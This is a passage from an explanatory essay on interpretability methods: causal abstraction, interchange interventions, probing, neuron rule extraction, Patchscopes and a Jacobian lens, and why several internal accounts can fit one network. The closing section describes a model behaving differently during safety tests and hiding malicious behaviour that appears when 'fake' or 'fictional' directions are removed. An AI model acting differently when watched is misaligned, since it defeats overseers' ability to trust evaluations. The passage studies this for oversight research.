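*C*<sup>*S*←*a*′</sup>(*a*) = *N*<sup>*L*←*a*′</sup>(*a*),

where the superscript means that *S* or *L* takes the value it has on input *a*′. If a similar equation holds for the location of the third digit, *C* is a *causal abstraction* of the network. This means that each variable in the simple model corresponds to a separate part of the network, and that changing the part has the same effect as changing the variable.

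Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis and interchange interventions both move internal values from one run of the model to another. The mediation analysis measures how much of an effect passes through a component, while an interchange intervention tests a specific claim about what information the component holds.

### A test on language inference

Geiger and colleagues applied the method to sentence pairs built from templates, such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread", which contradict each other. A program labeled each pair by comparing matching words, then phrases, then whole sentences. A BERT model got about 88% of the test pairs right and a recurrent network about 46%, so the researchers wanted to know whether BERT had learned something like the program's procedure.

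They took 1,000 pairs that the network had labelled correctly and swapped internal states between them. For each phrase comparison in the program, they looked for the largest group of examples in which every swap, in both directions, gave the output the program would give. For almost every comparison, they found a sizeable group for BERT and a much smaller one for the recurrent network. BERT's best match for the comparison of the two object phrases was in its fourth layer, at the position of the adjective in the first sentence's object.

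They also trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict a piece of information from a network's internal state. The probes detected the relation between the object phrases at nearly every location examined, but swaps at only a few of these locations affected the output in the expected way. Information can therefore be present at a location in a network without the network using it there.

This is good evidence that BERT had learned part of the program's structure, but it is far from enough to show that BERT runs the program. The researchers tested each comparison separately and identified the groups from the results of the swaps, so the explanation can't be used to predict which new sentences it covers. It also doesn't account for BERT's mistakes, which the researchers excluded.

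### When different inputs need different accounts

A network may also use one method for some inputs and another for the rest. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 perfectly, then tested which of the numbers it had already added together at each layer. A sum may not be stored in a single neuron, so they searched for a set of directions in the internal state that behaved like the sum when swapped between inputs. Their score is the share of swaps in which the network's output matches the simple model's.

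The three numbers were still separate in the first four layers, and only the total remained by layer 11. In the layers between, no account of a partial sum was fully accurate, although "first pair first" was more accurate than the other two orders. Pîslar and colleagues suggest this is because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so it can use the first number when it processes the second but cannot yet use the third. GPT-2 therefore resembles network A more than network B but matches neither.

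A partial match is hard to interpret because, if 70% of swaps succeed, the simple model could be mostly right or completely misleading. One response is to assign different inputs to different simple models and leave the rest to a trivial model, which specifies only that the network computes the total. The trivial model is perfectly accurate at every layer but explains nothing, so an account is stronger the more inputs it covers without it.

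On a second task, with 64 logical expressions, models used alone covered at most about half of the inputs when every swap had to succeed, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. When only 80% of swaps had to succeed, each model and each combination covered all the inputs, so the results at that threshold could not show which was the better account. The procedure also assigns inputs according to which model fits them, so a combination may be a list of inputs with no stated reason why the network treats them differently.

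### Attaching rationales to parts of the network

These experiments all begin with a guess about the algorithm, but other researchers start from the network and look for the parts that affect its predictions. In *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023) weaken or cut the connections leaving one node of an image classifier and measure the change in the score for a class. They keep the nodes whose connections significantly support the class, then repeat the procedure one layer further back. This produces a graph of nodes for each class, which they use to create a picture of the relevant image regions. When a classifier mistook a white wolf for a malamute, the picture highlighted the top of the head and the body.

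The nodes in the graph hardly depended on how much the connections were weakened. Over 1,000 runs with different amounts of weakening, 98% to 100% of the nodes appeared every time. But the graph only shows which nodes matter. In the adding networks, cutting the connections from the intermediate sum would change the output of both A and B, and the graph would not show which pair the node had added.

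A rule in words is closer to a rationale. Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich (2026), in *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation*, look for single neurons that can change whether a language model's answer is right. They replace a neuron's activity with its average and record which answers change. They then learn a rule that predicts those changes from features such as "first operand divisible by 3" or "result in [175,200]".

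Across three models, on arithmetic and on attempts to get around safety restrictions, the researchers found 1,749 such neurons. For 399 of these (23%), the rule predicted the changes well on held-out cases, with a correlation of at least 0.70. For Qwen2-7B's arithmetic, the rules for 114 of 135 neurons reached that threshold on held-out cases, but only 41 did when the researchers fitted and scored them on all the cases. The second number would normally be higher, so the held-out figure may be too high.

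The search starts from rules about when the model succeeds. When the researchers derived these rules from shuffled labels, only 124 neurons ended up with a good rule, instead of 399. But starting with no rule and splitting the cases by their internal representations gave 342, so the initial rules helped only a little.

The method is also much better at explaining correct answers than errors. To check their faster search, Sovrano and colleagues disabled every candidate neuron one at a time for one of the starting rules. In Qwen2-7B, the search had found 120 of the 160 neurons whose removal broke correct sums, but only 11 of the 168 whose removal corrected wrong ones.

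Even a perfect rule of this kind describes when a neuron matters, not what it computes. If disabling a neuron causes errors on sums between 175 and 200, the neuron may represent that range, or it may carry more general information that the model needs only for those sums.

### Reading hidden states in words

Another option is to have the language model describe its own internal state. Patchscopes copies the state at one word into a second prompt and uses the model's answer as the description. In *Faithful-Patchscopes*, Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) took the state at "broccoli" from a prompt about purple broccoli and inserted it into a question about whether something was green or purple. The model answered green, so the description reflected what broccoli is usually like rather than what the original prompt said.

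Across four models, descriptions were less faithful by 18.84% on average when the model had a strong expectation of this kind. To correct for it, Gong and colleagues also put the question with the plain word "broccoli" in place of the copied state. If *l* is the model's score for an answer with the copied state and *l*\* its score with the plain word, the corrected score is

(1 + α)*l* − α*l*\*.

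In an invented example, green scores 3.0 with both the copied state and the plain word, while purple scores 2.5 with the copied state and 0.5 with the plain word. With α = 1, green still scores 3.0 but purple rises to 4.5, so the answer becomes purple.

This correction improved the results by up to 33% in relative terms. But the right answer in the biased test cases is always the less usual one, so a method that just avoided the usual answer would also score well. As with probes, a correct description of what a state contains does not show that the model used that information.

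Gurnee and colleagues combined reading with intervention in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. Their method, the *Jacobian lens*, finds a direction in the internal state of each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. Strengthening that direction makes the model more likely, on average, to produce the token now or later. To find the directions, they average the matrix of derivatives

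∂*h*<sub>final</sub> / ∂*h*<sub>*l*</sub>

over positions in 1,000 prompts, where *h*<sub>*l*</sub> is the state at layer *l* and *h*<sub>final</sub> the state at the last layer. They then convert the result to scores for tokens.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the lens showed "spider", a word that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the spider direction for the ant direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer in 70% of trials for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate step also took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the spider direction did not merely represent the answer "8".

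This is about as close as a rationale in words has come to naming a step in a large model's computation. The same work also gives a clear example of a readable state that played no part in one of the model's tasks. While the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" just as visibly whether the task was to name a famous author in the passage's language or to continue the passage. Swapping Spanish for French changed the author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but the model still continued the passage in Spanish.

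A similar experiment involved line length. Numbers appeared in the lens when the model was asked for the length of a line, which it gave as 46, but not when it continued a text with regular line breaks. Swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not move the line breaks. If asked why it had broken a line, the model might correctly cite the character count as the cause, while drawing on a representation that the line break had not depended on.

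The directions in the lens account for at most 10% of the variation in the model's internal state. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that the lens covers only single-token concepts, and that a state can be divided into these directions in more than one way.

### Several internal accounts of one network

A model's behaviour cannot on its own show which computation it uses, because several computations could produce the same outputs. Any argument from internal experiments fails for the same reason if several accounts fit the results.

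Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* on networks small enough to search exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 *circuits*, subsets of the network's neurons and connections that still computed XOR perfectly with everything else removed. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations as a series of logic gates.

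One reason for the large number is that people have to decide which activity levels of a neuron count as 0 and which as 1. Take a neuron with these invented activities:

| Inputs | Activity | Read as 1 if above 0.3 | Read as 1 if above 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.6 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower threshold and AND with the higher one. If the later neurons also have a consistent interpretation in each case, both accounts pass.

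Interchange interventions did not settle which algorithm the XOR network computes. Méloux and colleagues tested only two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's neurons so that every swap succeeded. These included matches for both algorithms. Networks A and B are easier to tell apart because we know what each one computes and where.

Having several explanations may sometimes be harmless. Several circuits can each be sufficient on their own, like the two sentences that both praise the aroma, and the full network may use them all. But two incompatible descriptions of the same neurons cannot both be correct about the algorithm the network runs. Choosing the simplest description still left more than one candidate.

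It is unclear how far the result extends to language models. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. But training a network on several logical tasks at once reduced the number, at least up to four tasks, and language models learn many more. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are toys, but it seems fair of them to argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears in larger models should show why.

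Researchers also choose what kind of account to give. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers in the 1990s described recurrent networks as *finite-state automata*, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read each word, rather than as circuits. Such a description could be just as accurate as a circuit description of the same network.

Internal experiments are still worth doing because they rule out accounts that tests of the outputs alone cannot. If every swap at the chosen location in network A gives the sum that "first pair first" predicts, we can reject the claim that this location holds the sum of the last pair. This shows how the network responds to a specified set of internal changes, but it doesn't identify a single true algorithm.

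### When behaviour is enough

Méloux and colleagues describe the pragmatic reply that an explanation need not be unique if it lets people predict and control the model. Many decisions don't even require experiments on the model's internals, because people only need to know what the output depends on, and a well-tested rationale shows that. A rejected applicant who can show that changing the pronouns on her CV would have got her an interview has grounds for complaint, whichever neurons were involved. The owner of the beer website can find the rankings that "funk" affected by rerunning the reviews without the word.

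It is not enough when people need to know how a model will behave on inputs unlike those they tested. Suppose the intermediate sum in our two networks cannot go above 20. This never matters with single digits, because two of them add up to at most 18. But given 15, 10 and 1, network A stores 20 instead of 25 and outputs 21, while network B stores 11 and correctly outputs 26. Testing larger numbers would reveal the fault, but someone who knew the order of addition would know which numbers to try.

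A correct rationale is also not enough to repair a model by editing its internals. A developer who wanted Sonnet 4.5 to stop continuing passages in Spanish might remove the "Spanish" direction, since the lens shows it clearly. Judging by the swaps, the model would still write in Spanish but would answer questions about the language differently. Retraining the model on examples would avoid this problem, because the developer would not need to know where the language is represented.

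The most worrying case is a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. Its answers during the test could all fit an innocent rationale, and more tests of the same kind would not help. In some safety evaluations, Gurnee and colleagues found words such as "fake" and "fictional" in the lens, and removing the corresponding directions could bring out malicious behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. Finding this required access to the model's internal state, though not a unique account of its computation. An outside auditor with only the model's answers and rationales would not have that access.
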